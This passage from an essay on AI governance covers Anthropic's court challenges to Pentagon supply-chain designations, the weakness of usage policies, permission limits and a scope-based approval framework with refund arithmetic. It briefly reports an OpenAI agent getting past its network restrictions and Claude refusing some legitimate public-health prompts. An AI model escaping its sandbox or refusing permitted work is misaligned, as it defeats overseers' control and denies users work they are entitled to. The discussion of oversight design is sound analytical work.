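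Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as saying that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under the law at issue in her case.

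In September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing tasks the department believed its contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

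On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing by the full court is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The September ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its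 systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it.

The dispute also showed how little Anthropic could do to enforce its limits. The California court found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The government's version had a monitoring feature that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the feature could not intervene. If an official had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic might have learned about it only from press reports. So there is no public evidence that the two limits prevented anything, or that anyone broke them.

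A supplier has more control before it delivers a model, because it can train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals work even if nobody is monitoring the model's use, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court's majority cited restrictions built into Claude to support the designation. If the ruling stands, companies that sell to the Pentagon have a reason to leave such restrictions out.

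Perfect enforcement would also have allowed most of Maven's expansion. Anthropic's policy prohibited autonomous killing, but Claude could still help rank targets for an officer to approve, as it reportedly did in the Iran war. That use did not necessarily breach either limit, even if officers approved the targets with very little thought.

### Permissions and approval by scope

The organisation that uses a system can set limits that neither a supplier nor a legislature would think of. It can start by limiting what the software is technically able to do. In the payroll example, the company could give the agent an account that opens only the payroll folder and remove the password from the old script. The agent would then have to stop and ask, whatever it had inferred from its instructions.

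Permissions of this kind take effect immediately and do not depend on anyone's judgement at the time. They fail when engineers leave a gap, as OpenAI did when one of its agents got past its network restrictions in September. They also control only the software. If a hospital stops its deterioration tool from assigning beds, a tired doctor can still give the bed to the first patient on the tool's list. The hospital could make this less likely by removing the ranking from her screen.

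Other changes require a fresh decision by people. Under the November 2026 framework *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, a company approves a use at a particular scope. That scope includes the number of cases, the people affected, any cap on transactions, how closely staff review the output, and the system's authority. Authority has four levels: recommending, acting after a person approves, acting alone within a cap, and acting alone without one. Evidence from a lower level never counts towards approval at a higher one, and evidence gathered while staff checked every case never counts once they check only a sample.

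An invented example shows why a tool needs new approval even when only the number of cases grows. A company's system issues refunds, 1% of which are unsafe, and each unsafe refund costs the company $200. The company will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. Its staff can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they check.

| | Pilot | Proposed expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a day | 300 | 1,644 |
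| Expected annual loss with no checks | $219,000 | $1,200,120 |
| Share of unsafe refunds that staff must catch | 0% | 75% |
| Share that they would catch | 85% | 31% |
| Expected annual loss with checks | $32,850 | $827,820 |

During the pilot, the company would stay within its limit even if nobody checked anything, so a successful pilot is weak evidence that the checks are good enough for the expansion. At 1,644 refunds a day, staff would check little more than a third of them. The company could safely expand to about 920 refunds a day, or raise its capacity to 1,451 checks a day.

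The framework also requires the company to test its checks by planting unsafe requests among the real ones. If staff catch all 59 planted requests, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of requests like those. If it plants only 29 and staff catch them all, it can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90%. The planted requests have to resemble the real ones, and the test doesn't measure how common unsafe requests are.

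The company can evade its own limit by changing it. In a variant of the example, automated checks at full volume bring a net benefit of about $2.01 million a year but leave an expected loss of $333,033, which is 11% over the limit. Cutting the volume to 1,400 refunds a day brings the loss within the limit but reduces the benefit to about $1.71 million. A manager who could raise the limit by about $33,000 would gain about $300,000, and might well call the old limit too cautious. Someone who doesn't share in that gain should have to approve the change.

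All the cases in the framework are synthetic, and its thresholds still need testing in real organisations. Its software passes 279 tests, which is evidence that the code follows the rules but not that the rules prevent harm. A hospital would also find the framework harder to apply than a shop would, because the shop knows what a wrong refund costs. Before the hospital could set a limit on expected losses from wrong decisions about who gets a bed, it would have to agree on a principle for allocating beds.

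The hospital's problem might not trigger a new approval, because on paper the software would still only recommend, even after staff began to follow its ranking by habit. To catch that change, the hospital would have to use the test from the SCHUFA case and regularly measure how often the patient at the top of the list gets the bed, and how often doctors who haven't seen the list choose someone else. It could require a new approval when the choices of doctors who see the list and those who don't differ by more than an agreed amount. A low threshold would mean frequent reviews of a tool that may be helping, while a high one would let staff follow the ranking by habit for longer before anyone reviewed it.
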